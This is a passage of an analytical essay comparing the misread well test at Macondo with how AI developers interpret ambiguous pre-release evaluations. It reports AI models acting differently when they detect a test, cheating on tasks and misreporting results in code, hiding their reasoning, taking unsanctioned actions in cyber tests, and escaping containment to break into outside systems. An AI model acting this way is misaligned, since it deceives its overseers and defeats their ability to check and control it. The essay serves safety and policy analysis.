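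In 2023 the Interior Department, which oversees the agency, said the 2019 revision had "weakened certain safety provisions". The department reversed or changed some of them, mainly on blowout preventers. In February 2026 it proposed loosening the rule again. The proposal (Federal Register, 2026) would give companies 120 days instead of 90 to start investigating a failed blowout preventer and cut some paperwork, but would not affect the negative pressure test. The government estimated the changes would save about $434,000 over ten years, which is less than BP paid to rent the Deepwater Horizon for one day.

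A change to the regulator itself could matter more. Stevenson's *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (2026) reported in July that the Interior Department was combining its two offshore bureaus, a move that Democrats and environmentalists said reversed key reforms made after Macondo. Oil & Gas Online's *Department Of The Interior Proposes Targeted Updates To Arctic Exploratory Drilling Rule* shows that by August the department was proposing Arctic drilling rules through the Marine Minerals Administration. This is apparently the merged agency.

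The National Academies' *Summary of Chapter Conclusions* (2023) had listed the creation of a separate safety bureau among the "strong, positive improvements" since 2010. The merger does not change what companies must submit before a test. But the rule relies on the officials who read the applications to spot a bad pass criterion, and it is too early to know how the merger will affect those officials.

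### Losses of well control before and after

The regulator, BSEE, publishes yearly counts of losses of well control. The figures below for 2007 to 2009 come from its *Incident Statistics and Summaries 1996-2012 ytd*, and the later ones from its *Offshore Incident Statistics*. In the second source, years before 2018 are fiscal years, which start in October.

| Period | Losses of well control | Average per year |
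|---|---|---|
| 2007 to 2009 | 21 | 7.0 |
| 2011 to 2017 | 26 | 3.7 |
| 2018 to 2025 | 18 | 2.3 |

Several things cast doubt on this apparently large improvement. The two sources' counts differ where they overlap. For 2009, the older source lists six losses and the newer one three, and the difference between calendar and fiscal years may not fully explain the gap. The newer source's highest count since 2010 is nine, in 2013, three years after the test became compulsory.

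The amount of drilling also changed. The National Academies' *Available Empirical Indicators of Offshore Industry Risk Profile* (2023) reports losses per million hours worked on drilling and other well operations. That rate fell to zero by 2017, but in 2021, with only four losses, it was almost twice as high as in 2013. If both figures are right, people worked only about a quarter as many hours on wells in 2021 as in 2013, so the drop in the number of losses may be partly due to less work.

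Most of these events also had little in common with Macondo. BSEE's *Loss of Well Control* classifies half of the 28 losses from 2007 to 2011 as failures of surface equipment. Bud's Offshore Energy judged that none of the four losses in 2021 had seriously threatened workers or the environment. Three of those four were flows of water early in drilling, long before a crew would run a final negative pressure test. A rule about that test could hardly have prevented them, so counting them is a poor way to measure whether the rule works.

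Counting only disasters avoids this problem, but there are very few of them. The National Academies noted that after a series of major offshore accidents up to 1989, 20 years passed before Montara and Macondo. Suppose, for illustration, that under the old rules US waters would have a blowout like Macondo once every 20 years on average. The chance of going 16 years without one would be e^(−16/20), or about 45 percent. If the new rules had halved the risk, the chance would be about 67 percent.

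The years without a blowout since 2010 are therefore only about 1.5 times as likely if the rules halved the risk as if they did nothing. The old level of risk would look implausible only after about 60 years without a blowout, because a gap that long has just a 5 percent chance of happening at that level of risk. By then, drilling would have changed too much to credit the rules alone.

The before-and-after figures therefore don't show whether the rules work. The main argument for the rules is that they would have required a second barrier and a sound pass criterion at Macondo, each of which would have made the blowout less likely.

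Company files may already contain better evidence than the regulator's incident tables. The tables have no category for a misread test, and they would not include a crew that explained away a bad reading on a sound well. But companies have to record every negative pressure test, including those that nobody reported as failures. Researchers could use these records to count how often pressure came back after bleeding, and to check what the crew decided it meant and whether a retest agreed. That would show how often crews explain away bad readings, without waiting for another blowout.

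## How unclear results are read in AI evaluations before release

Companies that build large AI models test them before release and, like the men on the rig, sometimes get unclear results. They publish the results in system cards. Anthropic's cards from autumn 2026 contain several unclear ones. The company was fairly cautious about those on biological weapons, but its reasons for discounting two others, on manipulation and on the automation of AI research, are weaker.

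### What developers test and who decides

Pre-release evaluations test for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a weapon, and for misbehaviour, such as deceiving users. They also check whether safeguards block harmful requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers all of these. The two names refer to one model. Fable, the public version, blocks many requests about biology and hacking, while Mythos, the version for vetted users, has looser safeguards. Testers often measure dangerous abilities on a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards, because a model that refuses to answer looks less capable than it is.

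Anthropic compares the results with thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for catastrophic risks. It can still release a model that crosses a threshold if it judges that protections keep the risk low. OpenAI did something similar in September with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as the company's first model to reach its Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened the model's protections and released it, but planned to give only a group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities at first.

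Anthropic, which profits from releasing its models, ran most of the Mythos 5.1 tests itself, interpreted the results and made the launch decision. Outside testers also examined the model, and their findings contributed to that decision. A system card is therefore an interested party's account, and it is most credible where it reports something unwelcome to the company. Outsiders have begun to review the cards. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compared cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for transparency and verifiability, but did not evaluate the models.

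### Two thresholds for biological weapons

A model crosses Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known weapon. For each automated test, Anthropic had set a level it would consider notable.

| Test | Notable level | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1 | Above 0.80 | 0.81 |
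| Long virology task 2 | Above 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.221, the experts' average | 0.58 |
| Designing DNA that evades safety screening | All five criteria met for all ten viruses | All five met for one virus |

The model exceeded three of the four levels, one of them by only 0.01. Small differences on such tests mean little. When Anthropic updated its version of the image questions, two older models switched order, with Mythos 5 rising from 0.56 to 0.59 and Opus 5 falling from 0.59 to 0.55.

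Anthropic wrote that it was difficult to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 had crossed the threshold, and treated the model as if it had. This was the cautious reading, but it took fairly little extra work because the company had already built the necessary protections for earlier models.

The DNA result, by contrast, made the model look less dangerous, but Anthropic took little comfort from it. The automatic grading can reject designs that might work and accept some that would not produce a working virus. Anthropic therefore doubted that the scores reflected real ability, and it plans to drop the test. It lacks a developer's obvious motive for dropping a test, which is that the test makes its model look dangerous.

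The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns new weapons. A model crosses it if it can replace the world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic judged from mixed evidence that Mythos 5.1 did not cross it.

Experts who planned attack scenarios with the model rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (insights that few experts could offer). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. With so few raters, a disagreement that wide reflects differences between the raters as much as the model's ability.

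In a separate exercise, five biologists each teamed up with an expert in using AI models. The teams had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the teams included specialists in plant disease. These teams scored slightly higher than the other three, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best non-specialist team beat one specialist team on every measure.

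This result is some evidence against the conclusion that the model cannot replace scarce experts. Frontier Design Group, Anthropic's partner in the exercise, thought the non-specialists had largely overcome their lack of expertise, and Anthropic agreed. But a specialist in plant disease is not necessarily a world-leading expert, and experts in the other exercises had recorded serious faults. The model made scaling errors of a factor of ten or more, gave doses that turned out to be guesses, and rarely had a new idea. Anthropic's reading was therefore supported by evidence from the other exercises.

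The exercise did not measure how much the model had helped. Seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without it, but people can misjudge what they would have managed alone. Comparing them with a team working without the model would have provided better evidence. The card for the next model, Mythos 5.2, has the same weakness, as quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In one scenario 13 of 16 participants, and in another 14 of 16, said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.

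Mowshowitz, a commentator who regularly reviews these cards, agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher biological threshold. But he complained that Anthropic had not made clear what score would have crossed it, and called such judgements "a function of vibes", though he thought most of them turn out well. The complaint is fair, because without a stated score a developer can always decide that the latest modest improvement falls short. Anthropic still restricted access to Mythos 5.1's advanced biology abilities, which limited the damage a mistaken judgement could do.

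### A manipulation test that models may have outgrown

Anthropic also tested whether Mythos 5.1 could run an influence campaign, using simulated people as the targets. The helpful-only version scored in the range Anthropic associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the targets were not human and because the test appeared saturated, meaning scores were so close to the top that it could no longer separate one model from another.

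Saturation is a poor reason to discount a high score. A saturated test cannot distinguish a very persuasive model from an even more persuasive one, but a model still has to do well to reach the top scores. Saturation would matter more if the test had been too easy from the start, and in that case the problem would be where Anthropic set the threshold.

The second reason is better, because a simulated person may be easier to persuade than a real one. But Anthropic presumably knew that the targets were simulated when it linked a range of scores to the threshold. A trial with human volunteers could test the explanation, but Anthropic doesn't mention one in its summary of the result.

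The version that reached this range had no safeguards, so the score probably overstates what a member of the public could do with Fable 5.1. Even so, Anthropic handled the uncertainty differently than in biology, where it treated a threshold as crossed because it could not be sure. Here it called the evidence inconclusive and released the model with the question open.

### The threshold for speeding up AI research

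Another of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that greatly speeds up research, including AI research, because very fast progress could threaten international security. The company looks for a sustained doubling in the pace of its own AI progress that it can attribute to AI, and for models that come close to replacing its researchers. It found neither in Mythos 5.1. METR, an outside evaluator of AI models, also tested the model, and Anthropic described METR's findings as consistent with its own assessment.

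By November the margin looked small. Mowshowitz reported a new METR estimate that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and potentially up to 3. Anthropic still decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold, and Mowshowitz objected strongly.

An estimate of 1.9 that might be as high as 3 does not rule out a doubling. Anthropic could answer that a single estimate does not show a sustained effect, and that its models still cannot replace senior researchers. Both points are reasonable, but they mean that the threshold counts as uncrossed until somebody shows otherwise, which is the opposite of the rule Anthropic used for known biological weapons. One possible reason for the difference is that the protections for biology already existed, while acting on this threshold might interfere with the company's own research. That is a guess, and Anthropic's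 stated reasons may be the real ones.

Anthropic had also recently changed the threshold. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updates to the thresholds for AI research and for novel weapons. A revision can make a threshold stricter or looser, and the early versions may have been poor. Still, a threshold constrains a developer best when the developer finalizes it well before any model approaches it.

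### When the model recognises the test

Tests for misbehaviour have a further problem called evaluation awareness, in which a model detects that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, a good result is weak evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use.

Anthropic has sometimes responded by not relying on a test. Willison (2025) quotes its system card for an earlier model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which often said it was being tested when given scenarios meant to tempt models into blackmail, attempted murder or framing someone for a financial crime. Because the scenarios were variants of only three stories, Anthropic expected that the model had also recognised them when it did not say so. Anthropic did not trust the results to represent real behaviour and did not report them in full. This was a cautious reading, but publishing the numbers with the same warning would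 have let outsiders judge them.

A model's awareness that it is being tested can also distort tests of its ability. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a web research test and decrypted the answers.

More recent models seem to recognise tests more often, but it is less clear whether this changes their behaviour. In its card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported significantly more stated awareness of being tested than in earlier models, but "only modest behavioral effects".

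For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic looked for awareness that the model had not stated. An investigator reviewed transcripts of an automated audit using tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant the awareness was connected to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored at that level in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

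These figures appear in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a critique by LessWrong forum contributor cheema (2026). It mainly objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the direction or size of the awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. This is a serious gap, since a model that thinks it is in a test might behave better because someone is watching, or worse because nothing real is at stake. A reader who knows only that awareness influenced 43 percent of transcripts cannot tell whether the audit made the model look too safe or too dangerous.

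Measuring the effect requires changing what the model believes and seeing whether its behaviour changes. Another LessWrong contributor, peralice, tried this within days of the release of Fable 5.2, the public version of the same model. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026) describes a task that offered the model an easy way to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. That line reduced Fable 5.2's cheating from 34 percent of runs to 7 percent, but Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 percent.

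The author calls the work very tentative. It took a couple of days and measured the effect of one line on one task, and telling a model about a test differs from letting it work that out. But the design addresses the right question, and a fivefold drop is a good reason to distrust low cheating rates in tests that a model can easily recognise. Fable 5.2 still cheated on an ordinary programming benchmark with exploitable flaws.

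The same researcher almost explained away some of the evidence. Fable 5.2 had hardly cheated in most of the tasks in a larger benchmark, and its descriptions of its work seemed honest, so the few cases that the automatic graders had marked as cheating looked like grading errors. When the researcher compared the model's description with its code, it became clear that the graders were right, because the model had misreported numbers in the code.

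### OpenAI's simulated releases

Developers can make a test harder for a model to recognise by building it from real conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) describes one way to do this. The researchers take recent conversations with an older model, remove its last reply and have the new model write another. They count how often the new replies show a particular kind of misbehaviour and use that rate as a forecast. After the release, they count again in real conversations to see how wrong the forecast was.

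OpenAI tried this on about 1.3 million conversations with four versions of GPT-5, held between August 2025 and March 2026. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7. The largest errors were roughly ten times bigger.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the full paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports more mixed results. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates, although they had updated the method after the model's release. The table compares the simulation with two simpler methods. The first row combines results from several GPT-5 releases and covers only banned content, such as sexual material, because OpenAI's usual test of difficult prompts does not cover other misbehaviour. The other two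 rows are for GPT-5.4 alone.

| Comparison | Behaviours covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Was the predicted rise or fall correct? | Several releases: banned content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 | Simulation right for 12 of 13; OpenAI's usual test of difficult prompts right for 7 of 13 |
| Was the forecast closer than assuming no change? | GPT-5.4: those whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 | Simulation closer for 8 of 11 |
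| Was the forecast closer than assuming no change? | GPT-5.4: all 20 | Simulation closer for 11 of 20 |

Across all 20 behaviours in GPT-5.4, the simulation was not measurably better than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. It did better when a rate changed a lot, which is when a developer most needs a warning. However, nobody knows before a release which rates will change a lot.

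The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. It concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser tool as a calculator and presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues suspected that the simulated tools had not behaved like the real ones. To test this, they had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own real conversations, so that only the surrounding software differed. Most of the error remained, which supported their explanation. They calculated that with perfectly realistic software, the largest error for any behaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5.

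The evidence on evaluation awareness is more encouraging. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations came from a test or from real use, the model labelled as tests 5.4 percent of the real conversations, 5.1 percent of the simulated ones, and almost 100 percent of the traditional evaluations. So it apparently could not tell a simulated release from a real one.

The method is much less useful for rare disasters. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A simulation of a million conversations would have less than a 10 percent chance of including a failure that occurs once in ten million. If people then had a billion conversations with the model, that failure would occur about 100 times. Developers still need tests that deliberately provoke dangerous behaviour, and those are the easiest tests for models to detect.

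OpenAI studied its own method on its own models, and another OpenAI model did the grading. But OpenAI also published the forecasts that failed, which makes the study more credible. Outsiders can try a version of the method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations, though the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent private data.

### Testing time and commercial pressure

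There is more evidence that test results are hard to read than that developers hurry their tests. Release dates are public, but they are weak evidence of hurry. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the new models on 9 November, ten weeks after their predecessors. Those ten weeks are not the time available for testing, because Anthropic tests several versions of a model during training. But the interval does limit how long a study can take before a newer model replaces the one being tested. Anthropic says it may skip its most laborious studies for models that do not advance the frontier, because they are unlikely to change the risk assessment.

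Testing can also continue after the decision to release. On 22 September, 19 days after Astra's release, OpenAI (2026) added the model's results on updated versions of some alignment tests, which look for misbehaviour. This may be routine improvement rather than a sign that the first tests were rushed. To judge whether testers were short of time, we would need to know how many days they had with the final model and which tests they had to leave out.

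The most direct claims about pressure come from anonymous sources. The Axios report *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Researchers and other employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

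OpenAI replied it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. Neither reply shows what the company would do with an unclear result on a valuable model.

Two dozen sources show that the worry exists but not how common it is, and worried people are probably more likely to talk to a reporter. Company documents give some support to one technical claim the sources made to Mills, that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or give a false account of it. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, a model it did release, was among the most capable it had tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning. The company took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

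Before that release, Anthropic had already raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misbehaviour, from very low to low, after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes one of these incidents, in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

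The employees' fear about profits is about decisions executives have not yet made, so it is not evidence that commercial pressure has already distorted how anyone read a test. When Axios published its report, both companies were still holding back the models that worried their staff most.

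## How far the comparison between the well test and AI evaluations holds

The misreading at Macondo is a warning to AI developers only if their tests share the conditions that produced it. The argument that they do has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The test bears on a rare and grave harm.
2. The people who interpret the result expect a pass.
3. A failed test would mean a costly delay.
4. No pass criterion binds those people.
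5. They are therefore likely to explain away a result that points to danger.

### Checking the premises

| Premise | Macondo | AI evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Rare and grave harm | True | True of tests for weapons and hacking, though nobody knows how rare the harm would be |
| Expectation of a pass | True | Varies from test to test |
| Costly delay | True of a repair, false of a second test | Often true, less so where protections already exist |
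| No binding pass criterion | True, since neither company had written one | Partly true, since developers write thresholds but can revise them and judge unclear cases themselves |

The comparison is weakest on the crew's expectation that the well would pass. Each new AI model is usually more capable than the last, so a developer should expect its models to cross a threshold for dangerous abilities eventually. Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 as having crossed its lower threshold for biological weapons even though the evidence was unclear. Expecting a pass may matter more in tests for misbehaviour, because the developer has trained the model to behave well and has reason to think the training worked.

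The premise about delay is doubtful even at Macondo, where the men took their time and the bladder effect explanation came from employees of a contractor that BP paid by the day. Anthropic's greater caution about biology than about automating research is only weak evidence that cost matters more in AI, because it rests on a few decisions by one company, which gave other reasons for them.

The argument also leaves out the role at Macondo of an innocent explanation that people were ready to believe. Without the bladder effect, the men would have had no reason to ignore the 1,400 psi on the drill pipe. AI testers have more such explanations available. Simulated people may be too easy to persuade, an automatic grader may be wrong, or a model may misbehave because it treats the scenario as having no real stakes. Unlike the bladder effect, these problems do occur, so a tester can blame one of them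 in good faith and still be wrong.

Even if every premise held for both the well test and AI evaluations, one well could not show how often the conclusion follows. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) accept the same limit in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, which applies lessons from three disasters to AI companies. They chose disasters that investigators had documented unusually well, and they say that such cases show how organisations drift towards failure but not how often that drift ends in failure.

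### A known right answer

Experts knew that the gauge on a sound well should stay at zero once the crew had bled it properly. AI evaluations rarely have such a firm standard. In *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), published by MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, a former ExxonMobil engineer writes that safety engineers usually work from years of records and detailed causal models, while AI companies have benchmarks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as unsolved the question of how to define acceptable risk in a way that relates to actual harm.

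This limits what the comparison can prove against a developer. Accusing people of explaining away a result requires knowing what the result meant. Anthropic may have been right to call a high manipulation score inconclusive. Barkett and colleagues think the danger is greater because AI systems are hard to understand, and people cannot correct what they cannot see. That is plausible, but unclear evidence can also lead a developer to hold back a harmless model.

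A low score is often less reliable than a high one. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that tests set a lower bound on a model's abilities, since users may get more out of it than the testers did. A low score is therefore like the zero pressure reading on the kill line, which meant little until the line was shown to be clear. A high score is harder to dismiss, provided the test resembles the real task.

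### A model that recognises the test

Unlike a well, a model may behave differently when it is being tested, as the experiment on Fable 5.2's cheating suggests.

Running the test again would have been the best remedy at Macondo, because a second test with the spacer cleared out would probably have exposed the leak. Repetition is a weaker remedy for AI evaluations, because a model that also recognises the second evaluation may just produce the same result again.

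The ExxonMobil engineer's essay separates evident failures, which operators notice in ordinary work, from hidden ones. A flat tyre is evident, but a flat spare stays hidden until someone needs it. The engineer worries that training a model to pass tests for deception also rewards deception that the tests miss, which turns an evident failure into a hidden one. The blocked kill line at Macondo also hid a failure, but by accident.

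### Staged release

Oil and gas passed Macondo's blowout preventer less than two hours after the men declared the test a pass. An AI developer can go more slowly by giving a model to a few users, watching what happens and withdrawing it if something goes wrong, as OpenAI partly did with Astra. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) expects staged deployment, together with other standard safety practices, to reduce accidents significantly if companies do it properly. This is a good objection to the Macondo comparison for harms that are frequent and reversible, because a misread test need not lead straight to disaster.

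Withdrawing a model after release is a poor answer to harms that nobody can undo. A person who has learned from a model how to make a pathogen still knows it after the company withdraws the model, and a company cannot recall a model's weights once it has published them. Harm can also come before any release. Barkett and colleagues cite an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents escaped containment during an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face's systems. *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026) lists it first among that summer's safety failures.

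The work at Macondo also proceeded in stages. After the test, the crew replaced the mud in the riser gradually and still had time to notice that oil and gas were entering the well and to close it. They missed the chance, probably in part because they believed the test had shown the well was sealed. A staged release has the same weakness if the people monitoring the model relax once it has passed its evaluations.

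Barkett and colleagues would therefore require fresh evidence of safety before each stage. They argue that a company repeats NASA's error before the Challenger launch if it moves to the next stage by default and stops only when somebody proves danger.

### A budget and a race

Delay at Macondo was expensive, but BP held the lease, so no rival could take the oil while the rig waited. AI companies, however, worry about their rivals. The essay *A frontier AI company should shut down* reports that at least three of them have said, roughly, that they might prefer to slow down but that others would carry on recklessly. In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Bhardwaj calls the largest companies hostages of one another because each may feel compelled to keep up with the fastest.

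The competitive pressure on AI companies is probably stronger than the cost pressure on BP, and one company can do less about it. But Macondo is not evidence that competition distorts how people read tests, because there is little evidence that even the well's budget did. BP could have improved its test procedures on its own without losing anything to a competitor, whereas an AI company that binds itself to stricter rules may fall behind those that don't. This is a reason to make such rules a legal requirement for all AI companies.

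### Who draws lessons from accidents, and who objects

Writers on AI have drawn on industrial accidents for years, but very few have used Deepwater Horizon. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, cites Three Mile Island, Bhopal, Challenger and Chernobyl, as well as hazardous industries with good safety records. Barkett and colleagues use Challenger, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX. *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation* contrasts NASA's step-by-step testing before the moon landings with what went wrong with Challenger. David Robinson, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, draws on nuclear power and aviation. Chen (2026), in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, quotes his call for "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning".

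Even the ExxonMobil engineer, who took many examples from oil and gas, did not mention Macondo. *The BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill* (Lewis, 2026) does draw lessons from it for a new technology, advanced nuclear reactors.

Some comparisons with past accidents are careless. *The AI Risk Spectrum* blames the Challenger disaster on a missing seal, when the seals were in place and failed in the cold. Better inspection would address a missing part, but people at NASA already knew about the problem with the seals and had grown used to it.

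Barkett and colleagues make the most detailed case that AI companies resemble the organisations behind earlier disasters. They see the same commercial pressure, the same habit of treating past success as proof of safety, and warnings that do not reach decision-makers. They also concede that their evidence fits a more innocent explanation, that companies are learning under difficult conditions. They suggest distinguishing the two by checking whether a company revises its safety policy after new safety findings or after a rival's move. Anthropic's August revision of its thresholds would be a natural case to examine.

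Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, reject the idea that AI is too new for the lessons of older industries to apply. They point out that complex software has always behaved in surprising ways, and that its safety depends as much on the organisation around it as on its parts. But they also dismiss worries about hypothetical future AI, so their argument only indirectly supports applying these lessons to tests for catastrophic abilities.

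One of their examples, Silicon Valley Bank, is closer to an AI evaluation than Macondo is. The bank's risk department ran a stress test that showed its bonds were vulnerable to a rise in interest rates, and responded by changing core assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, and a run caused it to fail. Like AI testers, the bank's staff worked with a model whose assumptions they could adjust, and they had no gauge to check it against.

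The AI Frontiers commentary *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) makes the clearest objection to borrowing from industries like oil. It argues that AI risk changes faster than risk in nuclear power, often involves an adversary, is broader than the hazards of mining, and falls on society rather than on the company. It recommends learning instead from finance, cybersecurity, general corporate risk management and environmental protection.

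The points about speed and adversaries are sound, and a model that behaves differently under test raises some of the same problems as an adversary. The other two points fit Macondo badly. In the commentary, the typical accident in an extractive industry is a machine malfunctioning and hurting a worker, but Macondo involved several companies and a chain of small decisions, and much of the harm was to people around the Gulf. The objection is also mainly about techniques for managing risk, so it doesn't affect the narrower lesson about how people treat unexpected results.

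### Pass criteria fixed in advance

A developer can decide before a test which results would count as a failure. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) shows how this might work for hacking. It breaks the broad claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability into claims about particular tasks, and then into claims about particular test results. It also covers whether the testers tried hard enough to bring the ability out.

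A criterion can be wrong, though, as John Guide and Brian Morel's idea of what counted as a pass was at Macondo. The risk is greater in AI, where nobody has established how much harm a given score corresponds to. A rigid threshold also produces odd results for scores close to it, as when Mythos 5.1 narrowly crossed Anthropic's notable level on one virology task.

Letting people revise the line after seeing the result would fix such cases, but it would also allow what Silicon Valley Bank did. Kroll and colleagues describe a compromise that large internet companies use. Engineers and managers agree in advance on an "error budget", the amount of failure a service may have, and delay new features when the service exceeds it. Executives can usually override the limit, but doing so is deliberately burdensome and leads to a formal review.

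An AI developer could treat its thresholds this way and publish a reason for every override. The practice suits internet services partly because an outage quickly hurts the company that caused it. A developer whose model helps someone build a weapon may bear little of the harm, so it has less reason to keep overrides difficult.

### Testing the explanation

Under this rule, nobody could use an explanation to discount a bad result until they had tested the explanation separately. Barkett and colleagues similarly recommend that companies investigate odd behaviour in a model instead of classing it as a risk they have already accepted.

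The rule fits Macondo closely, because the crew could have tested the bladder effect in an hour or two. The rule would have to require a test that the explanation could fail. The crew did run another test, on the kill line, but apparently nobody had said beforehand which result would count against the bladder effect.

Developers can test an explanation for a result, as OpenAI's researchers did when they checked whether unrealistic software explained their worst forecast. A trial with human volunteers would do the same for Anthropic's manipulation result.

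Testing explanations for bad results takes time. AI evaluations produce many anomalies, and a trial with volunteers might take longer than the ten weeks between one Anthropic model and the next. Some explanations are also too dangerous to test directly, such as the claim that a model's weapon design would not work. A workable rule would cover only explanations that could change the release decision. Until someone had tested such an explanation, the developer would have to act as though the bad result were real. That would sometimes delay a safe model, but it would also give the developer a reason to test quickly.

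### A mandatory outside reader

Someone with no stake in the release could read the results before the developer decides. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, by Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, provides some evidence that this helps. They reviewed Google DeepMind's published argument that its AI was unable to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden aims of its own, and found concerns that materially affected how far the argument applied. This is one review, and reviewers who look for problems usually find some, but the company's own document had not dealt with these concerns.

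Mark Hafle came close to being such a reader at Macondo, but he let the matter drop when Donald Vidrine sounded sure. An outside reader therefore needs the standing to demand an answer. Barkett and colleagues propose that companies formally record safety objections and reply to them in writing. Kroll and colleagues warn that a critic without independence or influence may only make a decision look well examined. They cite experiments in which appointed dissenters had little effect when others saw the dissent as a formality.

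The Boeing case shows how outside review can weaken. Boeing's own employees did much of the safety analysis that the US aviation regulator was supposed to oversee, and the regulator's managers overruled their engineers' concerns. AI reviewers who depend on a developer for access or money could become just as compliant. Qualified reviewers are also scarce, because expertise in the newest models builds up inside the companies that make them. AI Frontiers suggests using internal and external auditors together, which would help with the shortage, but the external team would still need its own access.

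### Authority to stop

Vidrine and Transocean's crew already had the authority to stop work at Macondo. Nobody used it, because by the end they apparently believed the well was sound. This authority protects against a boss who ignores an employee's concerns, but it doesn't help if the employee no longer thinks anything is wrong.

AI companies may need a power to stop work more than BP did, since some of their employees say they are worried now. Barkett and colleagues want people outside the chain of command that is trying to ship the product to have the power to halt a release. Kroll and colleagues add that, besides permitting objections, the organisation must agree beforehand which concerns are decisive, so that nobody has to win the argument again each time.

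A mistaken stop could cost a great deal, and rivals would carry on meanwhile. Executives may also learn to avoid triggering one. The ExxonMobil engineer expects that a mature industry would halt at once if it faced a risk as large as AI's, but admits in a footnote that companies typically try everything else before a shutdown, "often including motivated reasoning".

### What laws and company frameworks require

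Three US states have passed laws regulating the largest AI developers. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that California and New York require developers to publish safety frameworks and to report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028.

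| Remedy | State laws | Company practice |
|---|---|---|
| Pass criteria fixed in advance | Developers must publish a framework but choose their own thresholds | Developers set thresholds and can revise them |
| Testing the explanation | No requirement | Developers do it when they choose to |
| Outside reader | Yearly audits in Illinois from 2028 | Outside testers contribute, but the developer decides |
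| Authority to stop | No requirement, though California protects whistleblowers | The developer decides whether to release |

Publishing a safety framework lets outsiders notice when a company changes a threshold, but they may still not know how much risk the company is accepting. MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, a 2025 review of five company frameworks, found that almost none addressed how much risk would remain after all the safeguards.

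The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would extend much of the California and New York approach to the whole country. Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2* lists reports on the risks of internal use among the bill's provisions. These reports would cover some of the harm that staged release misses.

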